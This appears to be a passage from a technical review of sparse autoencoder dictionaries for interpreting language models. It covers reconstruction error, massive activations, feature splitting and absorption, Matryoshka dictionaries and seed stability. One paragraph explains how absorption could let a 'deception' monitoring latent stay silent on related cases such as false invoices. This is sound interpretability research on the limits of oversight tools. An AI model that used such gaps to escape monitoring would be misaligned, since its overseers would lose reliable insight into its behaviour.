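The split could be informative because missing features should produce mostly linear error, while mistakes in using the latents that a dictionary already has should produce mostly nonlinear error. For example, activations might have two coordinates, $(a, b)$, with one feature along each. A dictionary with a latent for only the first feature reconstructs $(a, 0)$. This leaves an error of $(0, b)$, which a linear map predicts perfectly by copying the second coordinate. A dictionary that has both latents but ignores any feature weaker than 1 leaves an error of $(0.6, 0)$ on the activation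 $(0.6, 0)$ and no error on $(3, 0)$. No linear map can predict both errors, because it would have to predict five times the error for five times the activation.

Across the dictionaries, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The share was smaller for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation usually explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance.

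The linear map that predicts the reconstruction error does more than correct for reconstructions being too short. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, and a linear map could correct this by adding a bit more of the same vector. If it did only that, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

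### The floor in Gemma 2 9B

Engels and colleagues made their most detailed measurements at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries that use about 60 latents per token. For a dictionary of width $W$, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained fraction as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

When they added the linear prediction to the reconstruction, about 12.2% of the variance, the nonlinear error, remained unexplained at every width. Another part of the unexplained variance shrinks with width, and they attribute it to absent features that a wider dictionary would learn. A further 6.4% of the variance is linear error that, according to the fit, would remain however wide the dictionary became. The table gives the values of the fitted curves.

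| Width | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 25.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| 16.8 million (extrapolated) | 1.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| 1.07 billion (extrapolated) | 0.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 19.0% |

If the trend continued, a thousandfold increase in width could add latents for a huge number of Olah's rare features but reduce the unexplained variance by only three percentage points.

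But that condition may well not hold. The researchers had dictionaries of seven widths, from about 16,000 to about a million latents. Within that range, the nonlinear error stayed roughly level, both here and at layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. No dictionary in the series reached the floor of 18.6%, which comes from extending a curve with three adjustable parameters beyond that range.

There are other reasons not to treat 18.6% as fixed. At four other layers of the two models, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries got wider, although there were too few dictionaries at those layers to be sure. Allowing more active latents also reduced the error. Gao and colleagues' point about unlimited width applies here too, so the floor can't hold at every width. The figure is a reasonable guide to what another few doublings of width would achieve at this layer, but not to what is possible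 in principle.

### Whether the split means what it seems to

To interpret linear and nonlinear error, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which could be noise or anything else that a few directions can't represent. A dictionary's error then comes from the features it lacks, the dense component, and mistakes in estimating the features it has. They suggest that linear error comes mostly from missing features and the dense component, and nonlinear error mostly from the estimation mistakes.

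They tested this on artificial activations, using the reconstructions from a real Gemma dictionary so that every feature was known. They passed these through the dictionary again with some latents removed, adding noise to the input to imitate a dense component and to the output to imitate mistakes introduced by the dictionary. Their estimates of the two sources correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90.

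A second test used activations built from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 active at a time, and an imitation dictionary that contained only some of the directions. The test added no noise or mistakes, so the nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead it was nonzero, and it was largest when the imitation dictionary contained an intermediate share of the directions.

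When features overlap, no linear reading can fully separate the missing ones from the others, and some of what is missing ends up in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues argue that random directions are a poor imitation of real activations, which other researchers have also found. That is fair, but nobody knows how much the features missing from real dictionaries overlap with the ones they contain. The 12.2% could therefore include some undiscovered features, so it is better read as an upper limit on introduced mistakes than as a measurement of them.

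### The same tokens are hard at every width

Engels and colleagues found that wider dictionaries mostly do badly on the same passages as narrower ones. For pairs of dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they predicted the wider one's squared error on each token by multiplying the narrower one's by a single constant. The predictions were good throughout, though less accurate when the widths were far apart.

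When the two kinds of error were separated token by token, the linear error fell as the dictionary got wider, while the nonlinear error hardly changed. Using the nonlinear error as a second predictor improved the forecasts slightly, reducing their unexplained variance by up to 5%.

The researchers tried to predict the size of the error from the token's identity, the length of the activation, the number of active latents, or the model's loss, to check whether hard tokens were simply particular words or those with large activations. Except in the first few layers, where the token's identity was a better predictor, none of these predicted the error nearly as well as the full activation. So a token's difficulty seems to depend on what the model is representing at that point.

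The passages that a small dictionary describes poorly are mostly the ones that remain poorly described when the dictionary is made 64 times wider. A small dictionary can therefore help predict where a larger one will have high error, but widening the dictionary leaves most of these gaps in coverage.

### What the two kinds of error contain

Engels and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether linear and nonlinear error differ. One used the length of a vector as evidence of what it contains. If an activation is built from two perpendicular features, one with strength 2 whenever it is present and the other with strength 3, its squared length is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. A linear probe can predict this exactly by adding 4 for the first feature and 9 for the second. The squared length of a vector made of nearly perpendicular features should therefore be easy to predict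 linearly.

The original activations scored almost perfectly on this test, which gives some support to the idea that features are directions. Across 329 dictionaries, linear error scored well above nonlinear error. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, though features that overlap or vary a lot in strength would also lower the score.

In another experiment, they trained a new SAE on each kind of error. To make the comparison fair, they chose a dictionary of about 16,000 latents whose linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Another language model then wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each SAE and used them to predict when the latents would be active. Its accuracy was about five percentage points higher for latents from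 the SAE trained on linear error.

These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. If nonlinear error contained only a dictionary's own mistakes, one might expect an SAE to do much worse on it. Perhaps the mistakes are systematic enough for an SAE to learn, or perhaps the error contains a fair number of real features. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

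In the last experiment, Engels and colleagues measured how each kind of error affects the model's predictions. They added one kind back to the reconstruction, put the sum into Gemma 2 9B, and recorded how much of the lost performance returned. Both kinds restored performance roughly in proportion to their size, though linear error restored slightly more than expected. Nonlinear error therefore contributes to the model's predictions and can't safely be ignored. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that worked much worse without the errors of its residual-stream dictionaries, but its experiments did not separate linear from nonlinear error.

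### Two attempted repairs

If nonlinear error comes from choosing the wrong latents or the wrong strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. An SAE's encoder has to choose both in one step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that picks latents one at a time and adjusts their strengths as it goes. They kept the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%, and almost none of the reduction came from the nonlinear error.

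This result fits poorly with their own account, because if introduced mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error, careful selection should have removed some of them. But gradient pursuit is still greedy and may make many of the same mistakes. The dictionary directions themselves may also be slightly wrong, which no encoder could fix.

The other repair used dictionaries for the three parts that sum to the layer-20 activation: the previous layer's activation, the output of attention (which moves information between tokens), and the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately). Engels and colleagues could predict 6% to 10% of the total layer-20 error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error from the reconstructions of these parts, so these dictionaries capture a little of what the layer-20 dictionary misses. The layer-20 reconstruction itself predicted half of the nonlinear error,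 but they warn that this is partly circular, because the error is defined by subtracting that reconstruction.

### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

The direction of the error is also disputed. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that reconstructions damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. In GPT-2, Gurnee replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction shifted the model's output probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Correcting the reconstruction's length made no real difference, so its direction had to be responsible.

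Gurnee called these errors pathological. If that were right, training an SAE to reduce its squared error would be a bad way to make it faithful, because the remaining error would be concentrated where it does the most harm.

Stefan Heimersheim, working first with Jake Mendel and then with Daniel Lee, replied that the comparison was unfair, a possibility Gurnee had also raised. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a model may hardly respond to changes in directions in which its activations never vary. If the space has 1,000 dimensions and later layers respond to only 100 of them, then on average only a tenth of a random change's squared length lies in those 100 dimensions. When Heimersheim and colleagues instead used changes that point from one real activation towards another as the baseline, the gap disappeared.

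The reply seems right to me, but it only removes the evidence that dictionaries make especially destructive errors. It also means that an error of a given size does about as much damage as replacing part of the activation with part of another text's, which is not reassuring when a fifth of the variance is missing.

### Medical text

If missing features cause much of the linear error, a dictionary trained on one subject should have less linear error on text about that subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* tests this on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical exam and biomedical research questions. The medical dictionaries explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries with a similar number of active latents. They also had less linear error, and their remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear.

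This supports Engels and colleagues' view that linear error contains features a dictionary could learn from better data. It also shows that the size of the error depends on the text as well as the model and the dictionary. The 18.6% floor was an estimate for general text and general dictionaries, so there is no reason to expect the same number for medicine.

Some of the gain may come from the layout of the examples rather than their medical content, however. The researchers put all their examples into one layout, mostly multiple-choice questions with answers, and a dictionary trained on that layout has an advantage in reconstructing it. The paper also concludes that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. That conclusion is much too strong, because the variance explained would hardly change if the dictionary lacked a latent for a rare disease.

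### Massive activations

All of these percentages measure explained variance, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows can be badly misleading. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a passage. Models must assign their attention to some token even when no earlier one is relevant, and they use these tokens as a default target. The enormous values help to distinguish them from other tokens.

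Because variance depends on squared distances, these few tokens can dominate it. Delisle and Tan studied ten models, mostly at middle layers, and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If that direction holds 99% of a model's variance, a dictionary that reconstructed it perfectly and nothing else would score 99% on variance explained.

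If $w_1$ is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the overall unexplained fraction (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the unexplained fraction of everything else is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported figure. For dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained themselves, with 64 active latents, the difference is striking:

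| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Unexplained, overall | Unexplained, everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Gemma dictionary is better than the Qwen dictionary on the rest of the variance, even though its overall figure is much worse and the Qwen dictionary's is nearly perfect.

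The problem hardly affects the GPT-4 and Gemma results above. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to the same length before training and measurement, so a token with a massive activation counts no more than any other. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall unexplained fraction on raw activations, but 1.03 times after this scaling. For the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Engels and colleagues studied, the typical ratio was also close to 1.

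For other public dictionaries, the ratio can depend heavily on whether extreme activations are included. The typical ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, Google's newer set, and about 99 for Qwen Scope, a set for Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Scope team had removed extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan also removed them from their evaluation, dropping about 0.8% of the activations, the Qwen Scope ratio fell to about 1.03.

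Massive activations also distort judgements about which latents matter. A TopK dictionary can rebuild the dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with several whose components in other directions cancel out. For example, the latents $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with strength 5, add up to $(6, 0)$. Removing either latent changes the reconstruction to $(3, -4)$ or $(3, 4)$, which is wrong in both coordinates. Each latent then seems very important to the model, although the model may have no feature in either latent's direction.

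TopK training doesn't favor the single latent, because it limits how many latents are active and not how strong they are. An L1 penalty does favor it, because the pair has a total strength of 10 and the single latent has a strength of only 6. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In the five models where the problem was worst, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with the 19 to 27 expected among 50 latents chosen at random. A small L1 penalty largely fixed this in GPT-2, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

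Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the direction back afterwards. Engels and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, with a small separate channel for components that are hard to code sparsely. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's method cut the error outside the dominant direction by 34% and the damage to the model's predictions by 44%. A standard dictionary for that model used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the dominant direction when processing massive tokens.

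In Gemma-2-9B, the same change reduced the error by less than 1%. Across the nine models in this comparison, the improved dictionaries still left 11% to 28% of the remaining variance unexplained. Massive activations can greatly inflate a dictionary's score, but they account for little of the error in most of these models.

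## Feature splitting and absorption: base64 text and first letters

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still mislead someone interpreting it. Information about one concept may be spread over several latents or contained in a latent labeled as something else. Widening the dictionary reduces reconstruction error but tends to make both problems worse.

### The base64 latents

Bricken and colleagues found feature splitting, the milder problem, in their one-layer model. In their dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent seemed to activate on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, a base64 latent they studied in detail did not activate on some base64 strings, and two other latents covered those.

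Two of the three were easy to explain, since one fired mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. They predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent predicted digits far less strongly. This is probably a result of tokenization. Two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

The third latent had no obvious rule. The researchers' first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the passages that most activated each latent, and only the third latent's contained readable text. So the model distinguishes base64 that encodes ordinary text from other base64, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

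This replacement of a broad latent by narrower ones is called feature splitting. It continued in the dictionary of 16,384 latents, which had many more latents for base64. Latents from a narrower dictionary can also merge when the dictionary gets wider, so the pattern isn't always a tree.

Splitting did little harm here, because the three latents together covered about the same tokens as the original one and added detail. But detecting base64 with the wider dictionary requires finding all three, and someone who found only the letter and digit latents could miss the strings that encode text.

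### A gap in "starts with S"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a worse variant, in which the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some tokens it should cover. They studied the first letter of a word because it has an indisputable right answer for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", and took the activations on the word "dog".

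For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations. They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates, but these latents did not identify first letters as well as the probes did in any of the dictionaries. Latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to be rarely wrong when active but missed many words. With a high L0, the latents missed fewer words but were also active on many wrong ones.

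In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents trained on layer 3, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could name its first letter. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

The "short" latent carried the missing information. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as the broad latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the broad latent did on other S-words. It therefore added roughly as much "starts with S" information to the reconstruction as the broad latent did for those words.

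The researchers tested this by setting latents to zero and measuring how much the model's score for the right letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they first subtracted the probe's direction from that latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent to spell the word.

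### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general test. They first accounted for ordinary splitting, because some dictionaries split one concept between separate latents, such as one for capital "L" and one for lowercase "l". They counted an additional latent as part of the concept if adding it to a small classifier raised the classifier's accuracy score by more than 0.03. They then collected the words on which none of these latents activated but the probe was correct.

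A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had the largest estimated effect on the model's spelling of it, by a margin of at least 1.0, and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. In the "short" example, the largest effect was above 6 and all the others were well below 0.5. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

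Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets that they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It showed no clear pattern across layers, and the letters most affected differed from one dictionary to another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

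Bussmann and colleagues also show the effect of dictionary width in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which activated on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". A dictionary of 1,000 latents had a separate "Lily" latent, and its latent for female words did not activate on "Lily".

The test probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the broad latent is only weakened. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information from the word to the position where it produces the answer.

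However, first letters may be an unusually bad case, since "short" always begins with S and few concepts are tied together so strictly. Shi and colleagues raise the more basic concern that the test uses a trained probe as the ground truth. The model might not use a single "starts with S" unit for all S-words, so a dictionary with a gap could be describing the model correctly. The removal experiment partly addresses this concern by showing that the model uses the probe's direction on "short", though it leaves open whether that direction is one separate feature in the model.

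### Why sparsity rewards the gap

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along a direction $f_1$ and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction $f_2$, so the activation on "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs two active latents to reconstruct this activation. But if the "short" latent points along $f_1 + f_2$, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly by itself, as long as the "starts with S" latent is inactive.

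Chanin and colleagues describe the stages in between with a number $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the broad latent has strength $1-\delta$ and the "short" latent adds $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The sum is always right:

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

If "short" has frequency $p$ and all other S-words together have frequency $q$, the average L1 penalty is

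$$p(2-\delta) + q.$$

The penalty falls as $\delta$ grows, so training favours more absorption. With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.20$, full absorption lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25. This version allows the "short" latent's direction to be longer than 1, which Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, for example, do not. With directions of length 1, full absorption still lowers the penalty, to about 0.27.

As Shi and colleagues point out, this argument compares only one family of solutions, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary has gaps. But Chanin and colleagues found the predicted result in small experiments. They trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations built from four known features. Each latent matched one feature when the features occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the broader feature's latent did not activate if both were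 present.

The effect doesn't require the narrow feature to always occur with the broad one. When the narrow feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, the broad latent was still active on the overlap, but at 0.67 of its usual strength. When the broad feature varied in strength, its latent typically fell to about 0.2 on the overlap and sometimes to zero. TopK dictionaries had gaps too, although they have no L1 penalty, because using one fewer latent for a feature leaves one more to reconstruct something else.

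### What the label hides

The broad latent is most active on passages full of words beginning with S, so "starts with S" is a natural label. Even a careful reader could not guess from this label that the latent is inactive on "short", and they have no particular reason to look at passages where it is inactive.

Measures of fit don't reveal the gap either. In the calculation above, the dictionary explains 100% of the variance with or without it. A dictionary could therefore eliminate the reconstruction errors in GPT-4 and Gemma 2 and still have this kind of incompleteness.

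Absorption could cause serious problems for monitoring. Suppose a dictionary has a latent labelled "deception", and a narrower latent for false invoices has absorbed part of its direction. An alarm triggered by the "deception" latent would not go off for false invoices. The narrower latent would be active, but its label might mention only accounting.

Interventions can fail in the same way. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter Gemma-2-2B gave for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best dictionaries, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption is one plausible reason, because switching off the "starts with S" latent has no effect on a word for which it was already inactive.

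Absorption may also explain some of the cases in which Turner, Jermyn and Batson found a latent inactive although its concept was present.

### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a method called SAE stitching to separate latents in a wider dictionary that add new information from those that only divide up what a narrower dictionary already represents. They added a latent from the wider dictionary to the narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had added new information. If it rose, the narrower dictionary already represented that information, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

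Testing every combination would take far too much computation, but the researchers could mostly predict the result from how closely the latent's direction matched its nearest neighbour in the narrower dictionary. For GPT-2 dictionaries, they treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity to that neighbour was below 0.7. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the best threshold was 0.4.

By this rule, 657 of the wider dictionary's latents were new when the width doubled from 768 to 1,536. One was for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary did considerably worse than usual on text where this latent was active. Adding all 657 latents to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the total improvement from doubling the width.

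The other 879 latents resembled ones that the narrower dictionary already had. Leask and colleagues replaced the narrower dictionary's versions with these, group by group. On average, the swaps reduced both the error and the number of active latents. By adding and swapping latents, they could move gradually from one dictionary to the next, up to a width of 12,288.

Some of the 879 latents closely resembled several older ones, which simple splitting would not produce. These are probably latents for combinations, which sparsity favours. In Leask and colleagues' example, a dictionary with six latents has one for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", but then has no latent for "blue".

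### Latents made of smaller parts

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. This meta-SAE takes the latents' directions as input, rather than activations, and is trained to reconstruct each direction from a smaller set of "meta-latents". For a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent.

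The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby had parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. The first-letter parts are expected under absorption, since a latent for a particular word can also carry the direction for its first letter.

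To check that the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its closest match in that dictionary only slightly worsened the results.

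Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They concluded that no single width is likely to provide one. Stitching suggests that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that many latents in wide ones are composites. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

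The evidence for incompleteness is stronger, because if adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the narrower dictionary was missing something, whatever one thinks about true features.

The evidence about composites is harder to interpret. The meta-SAE's parts only partly account for the latents, leaving 45% of the variance unexplained. Related features might also have similar directions without sharing parts. Bricken and colleagues suggested that features with similar effects on the model's output would naturally have similar directions. "Einstein" could then lie close to "scientist" because both make some of the same words more likely, even if the model represents "Einstein" as a single unit.

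Leask and colleagues also studied only two models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their results don't rule out that a different method could find canonical units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently economical dictionary would be unique.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for gaps. Their Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the latents of the smaller ones. In their main experiment, the dictionaries consisted of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors, so each dictionary has to reconstruct the model's activations using only its own latents.

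Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary can reconstruct $f_1$ but not $f_2$, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, the smallest dictionary misses both directions and its squared error is 2. This gap still lets the larger dictionary use one fewer active latent, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

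The researchers compared the method with an otherwise similar dictionary of the same width, trained on the same data from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Both had an L0 of 40:

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

The small loss in variance explained is expected, because gaps and splits helped the standard dictionary use its latents efficiently. With a higher L0, the two dictionaries preserved the model's predictions about equally well. In a separate comparison, with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the standard ones, so the Matryoshka latents seem to share fewer parts.

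Some of the other reported gains are less certain. Matryoshka dictionaries did much better than standard ones on two tests that remove a concept's latents and check whether this affects only that concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on both tests can fall as a dictionary is trained for longer, and recommends against using either. The audit left out the absorption score because it measures a specific fault rather than overall quality. Matryoshka dictionaries also did better when a classifier had to recognise a concept from only a few latents. A version of that test with more datasets was the most reliable in the audit.

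Nested training may also cause what Shi and colleagues call "hedging", in which a dictionary with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together. The innermost Matryoshka dictionary could be prone to this because it is narrow by design. With the frequencies used earlier, one S-word in five is "short". If the smallest dictionary has only the broad latent, changing that latent from $f_1$ to $f_1 + 0.2f_2$ reduces its average squared error on S-words from 0.20 to 0.16. The latent would no longer have a gap, but it would add a small "short" component to the reconstruction of every S-word.

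Removing gaps also doesn't necessarily mean finding more features. When Bussmann and colleagues tested models trained only on board games, where the relevant features are known, Matryoshka dictionaries covered no more of those features than other kinds of dictionary did.

### Keeping a core of useful latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, build on this method by selecting latents that matter to the model's predictions. They train a Matryoshka dictionary, then score each latent in the dictionary's smallest part by multiplying the latent's strength by how sensitive the model's loss is to a change along its direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. Then they train a new dictionary, keeping the encoder directions of this core set fixed and learning everything else from scratch.

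They repeated this seven times on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The cores chosen in the last two rounds shared 197 latents, out of a dictionary of about 65,000. New dictionaries trained around these 197 latents kept using them, while dictionaries given a random core of the same size learned to leave it inactive.

The new dictionaries had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka ones, but written descriptions predicted their latents' activity much less well when L0 was very low. The core latents were exempt from the limit on active latents, which makes the comparison a little unfair, though the overall trends were similar when the limit applied to them too. Finding the core takes several full training runs, but training dictionaries that reuse it takes no more compute than usual.

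The method fixes what each core latent detects, but the latent's threshold and contribution to the reconstruction can still change between runs. The 197 reusable latents are also a very small part of any plausible list of a model's features.

Two 2026 papers propose other fixes. *C²R* attributes splitting and absorption to training that measures sparsity one example at a time. It reports less of both, without worse reconstruction, when training also encourages consistency across examples. *Tree SAE* tries to learn the hierarchy of broad and narrow features directly.

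### Counting latents and counting features

The number of live latents is a poor estimate of how many features a dictionary has found. It can be too high because latents split, as when one base64 latent became three and then many more in larger dictionaries. More than half of the 1,536 latents in Leask and colleagues' dictionary reworked what a dictionary half the size had already covered. The count can also be too low, because a latent such as "short" or "Einstein" may represent several features.

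This affects Olah's estimate, which started from a count of latents. That count was too high if many latents were fragments of broader features, but it could have been too low if many were composites. We can't tell from the GPT-2 results which error is larger in a dictionary thousands of times as wide.

Checking whether a dictionary has latents for particular concepts is better than counting its latents, but it can also mislead. A dictionary could score 26 out of 26 by having a latent for every letter of the alphabet, even if those latents failed to activate on half of the words they should detect. A fairer measure would be the share of a concept's occurrences on which its latents are active. Chanin and colleagues could measure this for first letters because it is easy to list the words that begin with S. For a concept such as deception, someone would first have to correctly label a wide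 range of examples, including kinds of deception that nobody has thought of yet.

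## Whether there is a fixed list of features: tests across dictionary sizes, seeds and datasets

A dictionary can cover 60% of a model's features only if the model has a definite number of them. Researchers disagree about whether features are like chemical elements, which form a fixed list, or like colours, which people can divide as finely as they like. They have tested this mainly by retraining a dictionary with a different size, seed or dataset and checking whether the same latents reappear.

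### Dictionaries that differ only in their random start

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a model has a fixed list of features and SAEs find it, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn mostly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both used the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair them one to one and maximize their average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

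Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% in a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B. Sharing was less common in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents. Absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active, so it is probably not the main reason that latents weren't shared.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words.

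Some latents recur in many training runs, while others hardly ever do. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries, about 35% of latents were missing from all eight other dictionaries. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. This counts against a simple version of the optimistic reading that the model has a very long list of features and each run finds a different part of it.

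Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with a similar direction. On average, about 75% did. 52% of the latents had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% had a match in at most 5%. More training shrank this last group, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

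The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. This is partly reassuring, but both measures are averages, which hide the effects of rare features.

### Different directions in the same space

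An unstable latent may still lie in a subspace that every run finds. Suppose part of an activation varies within a three-dimensional space. One run might learn latents along the three axes, while another learns the perpendicular unit vectors $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$, $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ and $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. Every cosine similarity between the two sets is either $\tfrac23$ or $-\tfrac13$, so no latent passes the 0.7 test, but both sets span the same space.

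Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. But the shared space has an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so some overlap is expected.

They also built artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The method recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had chosen the features themselves, so a fixed list did exist. Seed dependence can therefore mean that the method fails to find the list, and doesn't prove that no list exists.

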